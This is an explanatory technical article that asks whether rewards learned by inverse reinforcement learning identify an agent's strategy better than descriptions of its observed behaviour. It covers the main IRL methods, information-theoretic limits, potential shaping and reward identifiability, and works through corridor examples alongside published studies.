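# Inferring an agent's strategy from learned reward functions or from observed behaviour

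## What do behaviour, reward and strategy mean here?

Strategy identification is the attempt to infer the plan or rule behind an agent's actions from a record of what it did. The agent may be a program, a person, an animal or a trading firm. The observer usually has little besides the record and must turn it into a description that a person can read or a classifier can sort. One way is to compute the description directly from the record, using measures such as how often the agent took each action or where it spent its time. The other is to use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a family of methods that infer a reward function, which assigns each situation a score such that the recorded actions would have been good choices. The scores then serve as the description of the agent.

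In a combat game, two squads of computer-controlled soldiers meet on an open field. An observer who sees only their movements wants to know whether one squad had orders to attack or to retreat. A squad that gives ground for a few seconds may be retreating, or it may be attacking and have just lost its front men. The observer can tabulate distances and directions, or look for preferences that would make the movements sensible, such as a liking for being close to the enemy, and compare squads by those preferences. Rucker, Adams and colleagues (2021) tried both descriptions on simulated engagements like this in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Strategy Identification*.

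### A corridor with three squares

Both descriptions use the same model of sequential choice, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has states, actions, transition probabilities (the chance of each next state after an action), a reward, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything from the past that matters to what comes next, a condition that some human rules of thumb break.

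Picture a corridor of three squares, A, B and C. The agent can step left or right, and a step left from A runs into a wall and leaves it in A. Entering C pays 1 and ends the run, every other move pays 0, and γ is 0.9. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state; "always go right" is one. A trajectory is the record of a single run, here A, right, B, right, C. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of the rewards still to come, with each step of delay shrinking a reward by the factor γ:

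V(s) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

From B, the agent enters C on its next move and earns 1, so B has value 1. From A, it earns nothing on the first move and 1 on the second, so A has value 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. No other policy does better, so "always go right" is optimal.

The same calculation can be applied to single actions. The Q-value of an action is the value of taking it now and acting optimally afterwards. Going right from B has a Q-value of 1, while going left takes the agent back to A and has a Q-value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. In A, going right has a Q-value of 0.9 and going left has a Q-value of 0.81. The gap is smaller in A because bumping into the wall wastes one move, while going left from B wastes two.

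Papers differ on what they attach reward to. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) attaches it to being in a state and starts counting from the first state. Under that convention, with the run still ending in C, the values of A and B drop to 0.81 and 0.9. B still has a higher value than A, and the best policy is unchanged.

### What people mean by a strategy

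"Strategy" has no such settled definition. Game theorists use it for a complete rule of what to do in every situation, which in an MDP is the policy. Rucker and colleagues borrow a hierarchy from strategic planning. A goal is what the agent has to accomplish (win the engagement), objectives are measurable signs of success (take a target, lose few soldiers), a strategy is a plan for reaching the objectives (be aggressive, be defensive), and tactics are the low-level moves that carry out the plan. An opponent can see only the tactics. Rucker and colleagues then map this hierarchy onto an MDP, where tactics are the recorded state-action pairs and the reward function represents both objectives and strategy. This mapping is a little awkward, since a plan for reaching an objective looks more like a policy than a reward. Their classifiers had to recover the order that the experimenters gave the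 squad.

*Behavior Pattern Recognition using A New Representation Model* (Qiao and Beling, 2013) uses two further meanings. In the first experiment, simulated agents move around a ten-by-ten grid. The experimenters write two reward functions, give each agent one of them with some random noise added, and let it act optimally. An agent's class is the reward function it was given before the noise was added, so "strategy" here means that reward function.

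Their other experiment uses the secretary problem, a standard puzzle about when to stop searching. An interviewer sees applicants one at a time in random order, can rank each against those already seen, and must hire or reject on the spot. Only hiring the best of the whole pool counts as success. Psychologists who watched people play found that three rules largely account for their choices, and all three use the notion of a candidate, an applicant who is the best so far:

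- the cutoff rule rejects the first h − 1 applicants and takes the next candidate;
- the successive non-candidate rule takes the first candidate to appear after k non-candidates in a row;
- the candidate-counting rule takes the next candidate once ℓ candidates have gone by.

For a large pool of n applicants, the best possible play is a cutoff near n/e, about 37% of the way through the pool, which selects the best applicant about 37% of the time. The three rules were easy to tell apart. Qiao and Beling also set the harder task of distinguishing agents that use the same rule with different values of h, k or ℓ. In that task, an agent's strategy is the value of its parameter.

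The definition of strategy gives one method an advantage before any data are collected. On the grid, each agent is labelled by the reward it maximises, so IRL tries to recover the label that generated the data, while a tally of actions captures that label only through its effects. If strategy means policy, the tally has the advantage, because counting what an agent did in each state estimates its policy directly. Two agents with different rewards but the same policy then belong in one class. In the corridor, for example, an agent drawn to C and an agent that only dislikes A both walk right. They belong in the same class if strategy means policy. If it means reward, they belong in different classes, but a record of their walking cannot distinguish them.

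It is harder to predict whether rewards or behaviour will better identify the counting rules in the secretary problem. The MDP that Qiao and Beling use there records only the current candidate's position, but the two counting rules depend on earlier history. In general no policy of this MDP reproduces them, so there is no true reward to find. (An MDP that could express all three rules exists, but Qiao and Beling note that its state space is exponentially larger.) An inferred reward may still help identify an agent's strategy, provided that agents with different k or ℓ produce different inferred rewards. Qiao and Beling make this argument for using IRL on agents that are not rational. If rewards do better than behaviour on the counting rules, that would therefore be better evidence about real agents than the same result on the grid. For the soldiers, neither description has an advantage in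 theory, because the game's own control software turns the order into movement.

### How IRL picks a reward

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) uses Stuart Russell's 1998 statement of the problem, which is to find the reward function that an agent is optimising, given a model of the environment and measurements of the agent's sensory inputs and its behaviour over time. In MDP terms, the observer knows the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor, but not the reward. The observer also has some of the agent's trajectories or, in the easiest case, its whole policy. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, always including one that is zero everywhere, so each method needs a further rule for choosing among them.

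Several of the methods assign rewards to states. To apply them to the corridor, we give the squares rewards R(A), R(B) and R(C). We also assume that the agent stays in C once it arrives and collects R(C) at every step.

#### Linear programming

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, start with the case of a fully known policy. That policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, the agent's action leads on average to at least as much future value as any rival action would. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains, Ng and Russell then choose among the rewards that pass this test by two preferences: a wide margin between the agent's action and the next best one, and small rewards overall. In one formula, they

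maximise Σₛ minₐ { [P₁(s) − Pₐ(s)] (I − γP₁)⁻¹ R } − λ‖R‖₁

while keeping every term in the curly brackets at or above zero and capping the size of each reward. P₁ holds the transition probabilities under the agent's own actions, Pₐ those under a rival action a, and (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the list of state values under the agent's policy. The last term adds up the absolute rewards and charges λ for each unit, which pushes most of them to zero.

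The corridor shows how much the rewards depend on λ. Suppose the agent always goes right and rewards must lie between −1 and 1. With λ at 0, the formula gives −1, −1 and 1 for A, B and C. With λ at 1, it gives −1, 0 and 1. With λ at 2.5, it gives 0, 0 and 1, and with λ at 3, all three rewards are 0. The agent's behaviour is the same in every case, so anyone comparing agents by rewards of this kind has to use the same λ for all of them.

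#### Matching feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) is a list of numbers describing the state. For a driver the list might record whether the car is in the middle lane and whether it has just hit something. The value of a policy π then equals w·μ(π), where μ(π) is the policy's feature expectation, the discounted total of each feature along its trajectories:

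μ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ]

A policy with the same feature expectation as the expert earns as much as the expert does, whatever the true weights are. So the algorithm looks for such a policy. It keeps a list of policies, and in each round it finds the weights under which the expert beats everything on the list by the widest margin:

maximise over w, with ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1: minⱼ w·[ μ(expert) − μ(πⱼ) ]

It then solves the MDP for those weights, adds the resulting policy to the list, and stops once the margin is small enough.

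A simpler variant, the projection method, skips the optimisation and sets the weights to μ(expert) minus a running blend of the feature expectations found so far. If the corridor has one feature per square and the first policy always goes left, that policy stays in A for ever and has the feature expectation (10, 0, 0). The expert, who goes right, has (1, 0.9, 8.1). The first weights are the difference, (−9, 0.9, 8.1). The best policy for these weights is to go right, as the expert does, so the search ends. The linear programme gave weights of 0, 0 and 1 for the same walk at one setting of λ, and the projection method would have given different weights if it had started from a different policy.

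Abbeel and Ng say that their method need not recover the true reward, and that their guarantee covers only how well the learned policy performs. That is enough for training a robot, but less useful to someone who wants the reward itself as a description of the expert. The method also produces a series of rewards, and any one of them may not reproduce the expert's behaviour on its own. Rucker and colleagues, who used a version of the projection method, kept the reward whose optimal policy came closest to the observed behaviour.

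#### Likelihood

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a model that copes with noisy and imperfect agents. They give every complete path a probability that rises exponentially with its total reward, and choose the weights θ that make the observed paths most likely:

maximise over θ: Σᵢ log P(ζᵢ | θ), where P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

Here ζ is a path, f(ζ) is the sum of the features along it, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Many distributions over paths reproduce the agent's average feature counts. This one has the highest entropy of these, so it favours no path beyond what matching those counts requires. The gradient of the objective is the observed feature counts minus the expected counts under the model, so learning converges when the two match, much as in Abbeel and Ng's method. The formula is exact when each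 action has only one possible outcome. When outcomes are random, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

A related model predicts one action at a time, making the probability of an action proportional to exp(αQ(s, a)), where α expresses how reliably the agent picks good actions. This form is known in physics as a Boltzmann distribution. In the original corridor, with a reward of 1 for entering C, an agent with α = 10 goes right 87% of the time from B and 71% of the time from A. Ziebart and colleagues object to this model using an example with three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch. The path model assigns each route a probability of one third, while the action model assigns half to the separate route and a quarter to each of the others, only because of where the routes fork. On the trips of 25 Pittsburgh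 taxi drivers, the path model's predictions shared 78.8% of their distance with the real routes, compared with 77.3% for the action model. The difference is statistically significant, but it doesn't settle which model to choose for every use.

#### Bayesian and Gaussian-process methods

Ramachandran and Amir keep the action-level model and add a prior, a statement of which rewards were plausible before anyone saw the data. Bayes' rule turns the two into a probability for every possible reward. Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), write the likelihood so that the chances of the actions in each state add up to 1, which gives

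P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × ∏ₜ [ exp(αQ(sₜ, aₜ; R)) / Σ_b exp(αQ(sₜ, b; R)) ]

with b running over all the actions available in state sₜ. A Laplacian prior suits problems where most states have negligible reward. A Beta prior, with peaks at both ends of the range, suits planning problems with a few valuable goal states. Under a Laplacian prior, and with the expert's whole optimal policy known, the single most probable reward is the one that Ng and Russell's method returns.

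A classifier usually needs one vector per agent, though, so the distribution over rewards must be reduced to a single reward vector. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the posterior mean, since the distribution tends to have several peaks and the highest may not be typical. Choi and Kim give a counterexample with five states in a chain. One action moves the agent right with probability 0.6 and left otherwise, the other returns it to the leftmost state, and the expert always chooses the first. They estimate only the rewards of the two end states and centre the prior on the true values. Even so, under the posterior mean, the best action in the leftmost state is the second one, which the expert never chooses. The most probable reward avoids this error. Choi and Kim also show that several methods, including the path model of Ziebart and colleagues, are equivalent to picking the most probable reward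 for some choice of prior and measure of fit to the data.

The other difficulty is computation, because each candidate reward requires new Q-values. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, reduces this work by carrying the current best policy from one candidate to the next. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces a later sampler, ValueWalk, and compares it with PolicyWalk on control tasks.

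The Gaussian-process version that Qiao and Beling use changes both ingredients. Its data term consists of preferences: in each state, the actions that the agent took rank above those it did not take. Its prior is a Gaussian process, under which similar states tend to have similar rewards, so that evidence about one state carries over to its neighbours. The method finds the reward vector r that will

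minimise −log p(data | r) − log p(r | η), with r ~ N(0, K)

where K states how strongly the rewards of any two states go together and η stands for the settings that shape K. The method tunes those settings as well, alternating between r and η.

### Describing behaviour without a reward

The rival descriptions come directly from trajectories. For example, one walk down the corridor goes right twice, and another first bumps into the wall. For both walks, γ = 0.9 and the record stops when the agent reaches C.

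| Description | Right, right | Left, right, right |
|---|---|---|
| State-action sequence | A, right, B, right | A, left, A, right, B, right |
| Feature expectation (A, B, C) | 1, 0.9, 0.81 | 1.9, 0.81, 0.729 |
| Share of right moves in A and in B | 100%, 100% | 50%, 100% |
| Summary statistic: moves needed | 2 | 3 |

The state-action sequence, which Qiao and Beling call the feature trajectory, lists an agent's states and actions in order as code numbers. The trajectories must all be the same length. Qiao and Beling rescale the code numbers and average them over all of an agent's trajectories, which can misrepresent its behaviour. For example, the average of state 1 and state 3 is state 2, which the agent may never have visited.

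Feature expectations keep a discounted total for each feature but discard the order of events. They depend on the chosen features, on γ, and on the length of the recording. For example, the total for C is 0.81 in the table, but it was 8.1 for the agent that stayed in C forever. Rucker and colleagues replace the list of features with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two situations are. They define the result with a discount, but their computed estimate weights early and late moments equally.

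Action frequencies are the share of visits to a state on which the agent took each action. Choi and Kim use them, together with the share of time spent in each state, to estimate the policy. This requires repeated visits to the same states. In a game where no position recurs exactly, most of these shares would rest on a single observation. Summary statistics are quantities the analyst considers worth measuring, such as the length of a match or the number of casualties. They take very little computation and can be hard to improve on when the analyst knows the field.

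Feature expectations are a common alternative to the learned reward in these comparisons, and they are also the input from which Abbeel and Ng's method computes that reward. In the combat-game study, the vector that described a squad's behaviour was the same one given to the IRL algorithm.

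## Can a learned reward say more than the actions it came from?

The usual argument for learning a reward is that it can help predict what an agent would do in situations outside the recorded behaviour. Ng and Russell, in a line that The Gradient quotes, call the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". It is succinct because a few numbers can determine behaviour in many states. On a grid of 900 squares, a policy needs an entry for every square, but a reward that gives one value for reaching blue squares and another for touching red ones needs only two numbers. It is transferable because it doesn't include the environment's transition probabilities, which affect the policy.

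### When the environment changes

Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit the transfer argument to Stuart Russell. Even a slight change in the environment's noise level can make a learned policy unusable, with no straightforward way to repair it, while the reward still applies.

Suppose an agent can reach a goal with a reward of 10 by two moves along a ledge or by four moves on a safe path. Falling off the ledge gives a reward of −20 and ends the run, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the agent never slips, the ledge is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the path 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, so the agent takes the ledge. If each move on the ledge carries a 5% chance of a fall, the ledge is worth 6.27 and the path is better. An observer who knew both rewards could predict this switch, but one who had recorded only that the agent takes the ledge would predict wrongly.

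It is difficult to know both rewards, because the record of an agent that never slips contains almost nothing about the cost of falling. If a fall merely ended the run, the ledge would still be worth 8.12 at the 5% risk and the agent would stay on it. A prediction for a new environment is therefore only as accurate as the reward that the IRL method happened to pick from the many that fit. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) goes further, arguing that demonstrations alone cannot yield a reward that rationalises the expert, and that finding one is harder than learning a good policy.

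Rucker and colleagues apply the transfer argument to strategies. They suggest that a commander's plan, like a reward, probably does not depend on low-level matters such as the setting, while the tactics, like a policy, do depend on them. They also tried using the learned reward for prediction, replacing one soldier in a match with an agent that planned from it. The agent's path stayed near the original soldier's before diverging towards the end, which they attribute mostly to the small amount of training data. The experiment did not test transfer, because everyone else in the match repeated their recorded movements and so the environment had not changed.

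*Learning from Demonstrations* (Piot, Geist and Pietquin, 2013) compares a classifier that copies an expert's actions with two IRL methods, judging each by how well the resulting policy performs. The theoretical bounds favour the classifier. If it errs on a share ε of the expert's moves, it loses at most 2‖R‖ε/(1 − γ)² in value, where ‖R‖ is the largest reward. The matching bound for one of the IRL methods has an extra term for errors in estimating feature expectations. These bounds are very loose. At γ = 0.99, the value used in the experiments, the first bound rules out no possible loss unless ε is below 1%. On randomly generated MDPs, the result depended on the kind of reward the expert was maximising, and the advantage of IRL was clearest when the transition probabilities were perturbed. This is decent evidence that a learned reward transfers to changed dynamics, but the experiments tested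 imitating an agent, not telling agents apart.

### The data-processing inequality

To identify a strategy, an observer needs a description that differs between agents with different strategies. Let Y be the strategy, D the record of behaviour and R the reward estimate. The mutual information I(Y;D) measures, in bits, how much knowing D reduces uncertainty about Y. With two equally common strategies, it is 1 if the record always settles which one the agent has, and 0 if the record is no help. When an algorithm computes R from D alone,

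I(Y;R) ≤ I(Y;D)

This is the data-processing inequality. Anyone who holds the record can run the algorithm and obtain the reward, so nothing that the reward reveals about the strategy was missing from the record. Random numbers inside the algorithm make no difference, because they have no connection with the strategy. The size of the loss follows from writing the information in the record as two parts:

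I(Y;D) = I(Y;R) + I(Y;D|R)

The last term is the information about the strategy that someone who already knew the reward could still get from the record. It cannot be negative, and it is zero only if the reward keeps all of the record's information about the strategy. The best possible classifier is likewise at least as accurate with the record as with the reward, but a particular classifier trained on a limited number of examples may not be.

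IRL normally has a second input, a model M of the environment, which covers the transition probabilities and whatever the analyst knows about each state. The bound then becomes

I(Y;R) ≤ I(Y;D,M) = I(Y;D) + I(Y;M|D)

A reward can therefore beat every classifier that never received M, but only if M contains information about the strategy that the record lacks. M adds nothing if it is the same for every agent or if the analyst estimates it from the same record. Qiao and Beling allow the transition model to come from prior knowledge or from the observed trajectories, but in each comparison in their experiments, all the agents faced the same one, so the original bound holds there.

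In the combat game, by contrast, Rucker and colleagues built a separate model for each match, in which one soldier could move freely and all the others, including the rest of his squad, followed their recorded paths. Those paths partly resulted from the order that the classifier had to recover. M therefore contained information about the strategy that the behavioural vector only summarised, which may be part of why the rewards gave higher accuracy (72% against 61%).

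Feature expectations and action frequencies, like the reward, are summaries that contain less information than the full record. The inequality does not rank these summaries against each other, so a reward could remain more informative than feature expectations however many trajectories the observer collects, even if M adds nothing.

### A goal that changes sides

In a simple example, each agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a red square at one end and a blue square at the other. A coin toss before each episode decides which colour goes on the left. Half the agents always walk to red and half always walk to blue, but the record contains only their left and right moves.

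A red-seeker goes left in half of its episodes, and so does a blue-seeker. Even over a thousand episodes, their actions form the same kind of random string, so I(Y;D) = 0 and no classifier can do better than 50%. Once the observer also knows the layout of each episode, I(Y;D,M) = 1 and a single episode is enough. An IRL method with one reward weight per colour will give red the higher weight for a red-seeker and blue the higher weight for a blue-seeker. The method also tolerates noise. If agents reach their preferred colour only 80% of the time, one episode gives about 0.28 bits, and the colour an agent chose most often over five episodes is its true preference 94% of the time.

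This result comes mostly from the layout. A behavioural description that recorded "moved towards red" would work just as well without a reward. IRL contributes a ready-made way of combining the move and the layout. Suppose a classifier receives them as separate columns. Neither column alone correlates with the agent's type, so logistic regression on balanced data would give both a weight of zero. The type depends on whether the two match, and IRL builds in that comparison through its assumption that agents go where the reward is.

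The nearest published test is by MacGlashan and Littman (2015), in *Between Imitation and Intention Learning*. An expert crossed a 30-by-30 grid to a blue square while avoiding squares of three other colours. A decision-tree classifier learned to copy the expert's actions from four trajectories, and IRL learned rewards for the colours from the same four. MacGlashan and Littman also limited how many steps ahead the IRL agent could plan. With no planning, the learned reward is just a preference among actions, close to a policy. With one step, it has to resemble the value function, so it encodes facts about this particular map. Forty-five steps are enough to find the goal from anywhere in the tests. The table shows how many obstacles each learner hit on its way to the goal.

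| Learner | New start 1 | New start 2 | Goal moved | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1 | 4 | never arrived | 0.27 s |
| IRL, no planning | never arrived | never arrived | never arrived | 0.40 s |
| IRL, 1 step | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.83 s |
| IRL, 6 steps | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.68 s |
| IRL, 45 steps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.0 s |

MacGlashan and Littman also tried giving their classifiers other inputs, including the distance to the nearest square of each colour, but the classifiers did worse with these than with the plain state variables. This isn't quite the right test, because a distance doesn't give the direction to the square. The experiment also used only one map and one trial of each kind. Still, the failure after the goal moved is what we would expect from the coloured corridor.

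### Two routes to one goal

If there is now a wall between the start and the goal, with a way round at each end, the left and right routes each take four moves. One type of agent always goes left and the other always goes right. A single run identifies the agent's type, so I(Y;D) = 1.

If the IRL method attaches reward only to the goal, the two types have identical feature expectations, because both arrive on the fourth move. A likelihood-based method can't distinguish them either, because any reward on the goal makes the two routes equally probable. Either method returns the same reward for both types, so I(Y;R) = 0 and the observer can only guess the type, even with more runs.

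Giving every square its own reward would separate the two types, since squares on the left route would score higher for one and squares on the right route for the other. But such a reward, with 900 entries for a 900-square grid, is little more than a map of where the agent walked, and it would be misleading if someone moved the wall. The reward in the coloured corridor worked because it ignored where things were, but a reward that does so here cannot separate the two types. The analyst's choice of features therefore determines which differences between agents the reward can show. This matters in practice for soldiers, because an assault and a flanking move may be two ways of reaching the same enemy.

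### Why losing information can help

A classifier has to learn from examples which parts of a description matter, and a long description gives it more chances to go wrong. Suppose 100 numbers describe each agent. The first number averages +1 in one group of agents and −1 in the other. The remaining 99 average 0 in both groups, and every number varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. A simple classifier estimates the direction in which the groups differ, scores new agents along it and sorts them by the sign of the score. It classifies about 62% of new agents correctly after training on 10 labelled agents, and about 83% after training on 1,000.

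Suppose also that a summary reduces each agent to one number and loses a fifth of the separation, so that the groups average +0.8 and −0.8. The same classifier is now right about 78% of the time after 10 labelled agents and 79% after 1,000. It is much more accurate with the summary than without it when there are few labelled agents, but less accurate once there are more than about 175. Using the summary gives lower variance, meaning that the classifier depends less on which particular agents it was trained on.

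A reward has a further advantage over an arbitrary short summary, because planning links the evidence from different states. In the action-level model, every recorded action is evidence about the same few reward weights. An agent below its goal moves up and an agent to the right of it moves left. A tally of actions by state records these moves separately, whereas one reward on the goal predicts both. Suppose every square offers one move towards each of two possible goals, and the agent picks the move towards its own goal 70% of the time. If it visits nine squares once each, the tally has one observation per square, which points to the wrong goal 30% of the time. The majority over all nine squares is right 90% of the time, but to count it the observer has to use planning to work out which move in each square leads towards which goal. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018)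 makes the same case for IRL in general, saying that a few trajectories may be enough to infer the probable goal, while learning the policy directly is much less efficient.

The gain from planning depends on the task. In experiments by Piot and colleagues, the classifier did well when every combination of state and action had its own random reward, and poorly when rewards were sparse or depended on the state alone. They argue that looking ahead matters less when the reward is very informative. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) advises asking whether the reward or the policy is the more parsimonious description of the behaviour. For a four-legged robot choosing its footsteps, the reward is more parsimonious, and it carries over to new terrain.

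A reward can also filter out variation that has nothing to do with the strategy. On Qiao and Beling's grid, a chosen move succeeds 65% of the time, and otherwise the agent stays put or goes in a random direction. Feature expectations depend on where the agent ended up, so they include the effects of failed moves. A likelihood-based IRL method takes each state as given and scores only the choice made there, so failed moves matter much less. Such a filter can also remove the strategy itself, as with the two routes round the wall.

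*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) reports a related effect in language model training. Developers can train a model directly on people's preferences between pairs of answers, or first fit a reward model to those preferences and then train the language model against it. In controlled runs on summarising text, with the same data and starting model, the second method produced better summaries, even though the data-processing inequality implies that the extra step can lose information but not add any.

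Swamy and colleagues' preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so the reward is easier to learn, and learning it narrows the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward. They compare this to a maze, where learning the reward only requires seeing that routes reaching the goal without crossing a wall rank above all others, while learning the policy requires evidence about the right direction in every cell. To test the explanation, they asked for two-word summaries, which are about as easy to write as to judge, and the gain fell to about 1 percentage point. The gain disappeared when they scored summaries by word overlap with a reference text, where a good judge would need to know the reference and could copy it out. They measured the quality of text and did not identify any agent's strategy, so their work supports the mechanism but does not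 show how much it helps in classifying agents.

### What to expect from the experiments

If these arguments are right, rewards should have their largest advantage over behaviour when data are scarce. Pooling across states helps most when there are few trajectories per agent, and a short description helps most when there are few labelled agents. Qiao and Beling vary the number of trajectories and report that the advantage of rewards is more pronounced when observations are limited and incomplete. As data accumulate, a classifier with a full behavioural record should become as accurate as one that uses rewards, and more accurate if the reward omits something relevant. For agents that differ only in their route to a shared goal, behaviour should work better even when data are scarce, unless the reward includes features of the route.

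Learned rewards should also have an advantage when environments vary. More data need not shrink this advantage, because a classifier given only left and right moves cannot identify which agents were seeking red. The advantage should shrink if the classifier is also given the layout. An experiment that gives the environment model only to IRL therefore cannot separate the effect of the reward from that of the extra information.

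A lead that persists in a fixed environment is harder to interpret. The behavioural summary may have lost information that the reward kept, or the experiment may have used too little data. Swamy and colleagues expected their gap to vanish with unlimited data, yet it stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points at every dataset size they tried. They concluded that summarisation probably needs far more data than they had. That may well be true, but any gap that fails to close could be explained the same way, so the prediction is easier to confirm than to refute.

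## Does behaviour determine the reward?

An observer with an unlimited record of an agent in one environment can work out its policy exactly, but not its reward. Some of this ambiguity is trivial. For example, all policies earn the same under the zero reward. Melo and Lopes (2021) point out in *Teaching Multiple Inverse Reinforcement Learners* that this reward automatically passes the basic test for a valid reward. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number also does not change behaviour, because it scales every policy's total by the same factor and so preserves the ranking of policies.

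IRL methods exclude the zero reward by adding a requirement. *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2021) uses utility matching, which requires any policy that is optimal for the learned reward to earn about as much as the observed policy under every reward the analyst considers possible. The zero reward fails this requirement because it makes terrible policies optimal too. A third kind of ambiguity, potential shaping, is much harder to exclude.

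### Potential shaping

A potential Φ gives every state a number. Shaping a reward means adding the discounted potential of the next state and subtracting that of the current one:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced this transformation in 1999 and proved that it never changes which policies are optimal. The proof adds up the extra terms along a trajectory of T moves:

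[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The sum telescopes because each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero on an endless run if the potentials are bounded, and it is zero on a run that ends if the final state has potential 0. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy's total from a given start therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

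Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this to a conservative force in physics, where the energy needed for a journey depends on its end points and not on the route. They also recount the converse, proved by Ng, Harada and Russell, that shaping is the only addition to a reward that preserves the optimal policies under all possible transition probabilities. Jenner and colleagues show that this still holds when some transitions are known to be impossible, provided the agent might be able to control which of the remaining next states it reaches.

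In the corridor where entering C gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, let the potentials of A, B and C be 0, 10 and 0, with γ = 0.9. The reward for moving from A to B rises from 0 to 0.9 × 10 = 9. The reward for entering C falls from 1 to 1 − 10 = −9, and the reward for moving back from B to A falls from 0 to −10. The discounted return for walking right from A is still 9 + 0.9 × (−9) = 0.9. In B, the Q-values of right and left drop from 1 and 0.81 to −9 and −9.19, so going right is still better by 0.19. Even an agent that makes mistakes at Boltzmann rates would act the same under both rewards, because its action probabilities depend only on the differences between Q-values.

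Now add an agent that pays a penalty of 1 for entering C and otherwise earns nothing.

| Agent | Reward, A to B | Reward, B to C | Optimal behaviour | Distance from the first agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks C | 0 | 1 | Walks to C | 0 |
| Seeks C, shaped | 9 | −9 | Walks to C | 13.5 |
| Avoids C | 0 | −1 | Never enters C | 2 |

A clustering algorithm using straight-line distance would group the first agent with the third, although they do opposite things, and leave the second on its own. Rescaling every vector to length 1 makes the clustering worse, because the shaped vector becomes (0.71, −0.71), which is 1.85 from the vector of the agent that seeks C and only 0.77 from that of the agent that avoids it. An analyst therefore can't assume that agents whose raw reward vectors cluster together have similar aims, unless the analyst knows how the IRL method chose among equivalent rewards.

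Methods that attach rewards to states have less trouble with shaping. The extra term depends on the next state, so a state-based reward can absorb it only if all the next states available from a given state have the same potential. In the corridor, this forces all three potentials to be equal, which just adds a constant to every reward. (The constant is harmless if the agent stays in C for ever. If entering C ended the run, a bonus of 1 per move would persuade the agent to stay out.)

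State-based rewards are still ambiguous. For the agent that always goes right, Ng and Russell's linear programme gave state rewards of −1, −1 and 1 with its penalty λ at 0, and 0, 0 and 1 with λ at 2.5. These differ only by scale and a constant, since doubling the second set and subtracting 1 gives the first. With λ at 1, the programme gave −1, 0 and 1. Rescaling and adding a constant can't turn this set into either of the others, but the optimal policy is the same.

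### Agents that choose with some randomness

Noisy behaviour is more informative than perfect behaviour in one respect, because how often an agent takes a bad action shows how bad the action is. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out how far this helps. Their agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable, measured by the entropy of its choices:

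maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − λ log π(aₜ|sₜ) ) ]

Here λ sets the size of the bonus (it has nothing to do with the λ in the linear programme). The best policy takes every action with some probability:

π(a|s) = exp{ [Q(s, a) − V(s)] / λ }, with Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] and V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp{ Q(s, a) / λ }

Taking logarithms and substituting for Q gives the reward:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

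The observer can estimate π by counting actions, but the counts do not determine V, because any function v can take its place. For each v, this formula gives a reward for which Q(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) satisfies the equations above. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so V(s) equals v(s), and the best policy is the observed π. Cao and colleagues prove that no other value function fits this reward.

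Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions there are n × k rewards, but the action probabilities supply only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. The n missing numbers are the values v(s), which enter the formula like a potential with the sign reversed, so the remaining ambiguity is again shaping. The scale of the reward is no longer ambiguous, but only because the observer is assumed to know λ.

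A second environment can supply the missing numbers. Suppose two agents have the same reward but different discount factors or transition probabilities. The formula then gives two expressions for one reward, and setting them equal yields an equation for every state and action, with two unknown values per state. Cao and colleagues call the pair of environments value-distinguishing if

w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s′)] for every state and action

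holds only when w or w̃ is constant, with the tildes marking the second environment. In that case the two policies determine the reward up to an added constant, or else show that no single reward fits both.

In the corridor, behaviour at two different discount factors is enough to rule out the shaped reward. An optimal agent that seeks C walks to it at both γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.5, but the shaped reward explains this only at 0.9. At 0.5, an agent with the shaped reward would walk back and forth between A and B for ever, since each round trip from A gives a discounted reward of 9 − 0.5 × 10 = 4, while entering C gives −9.

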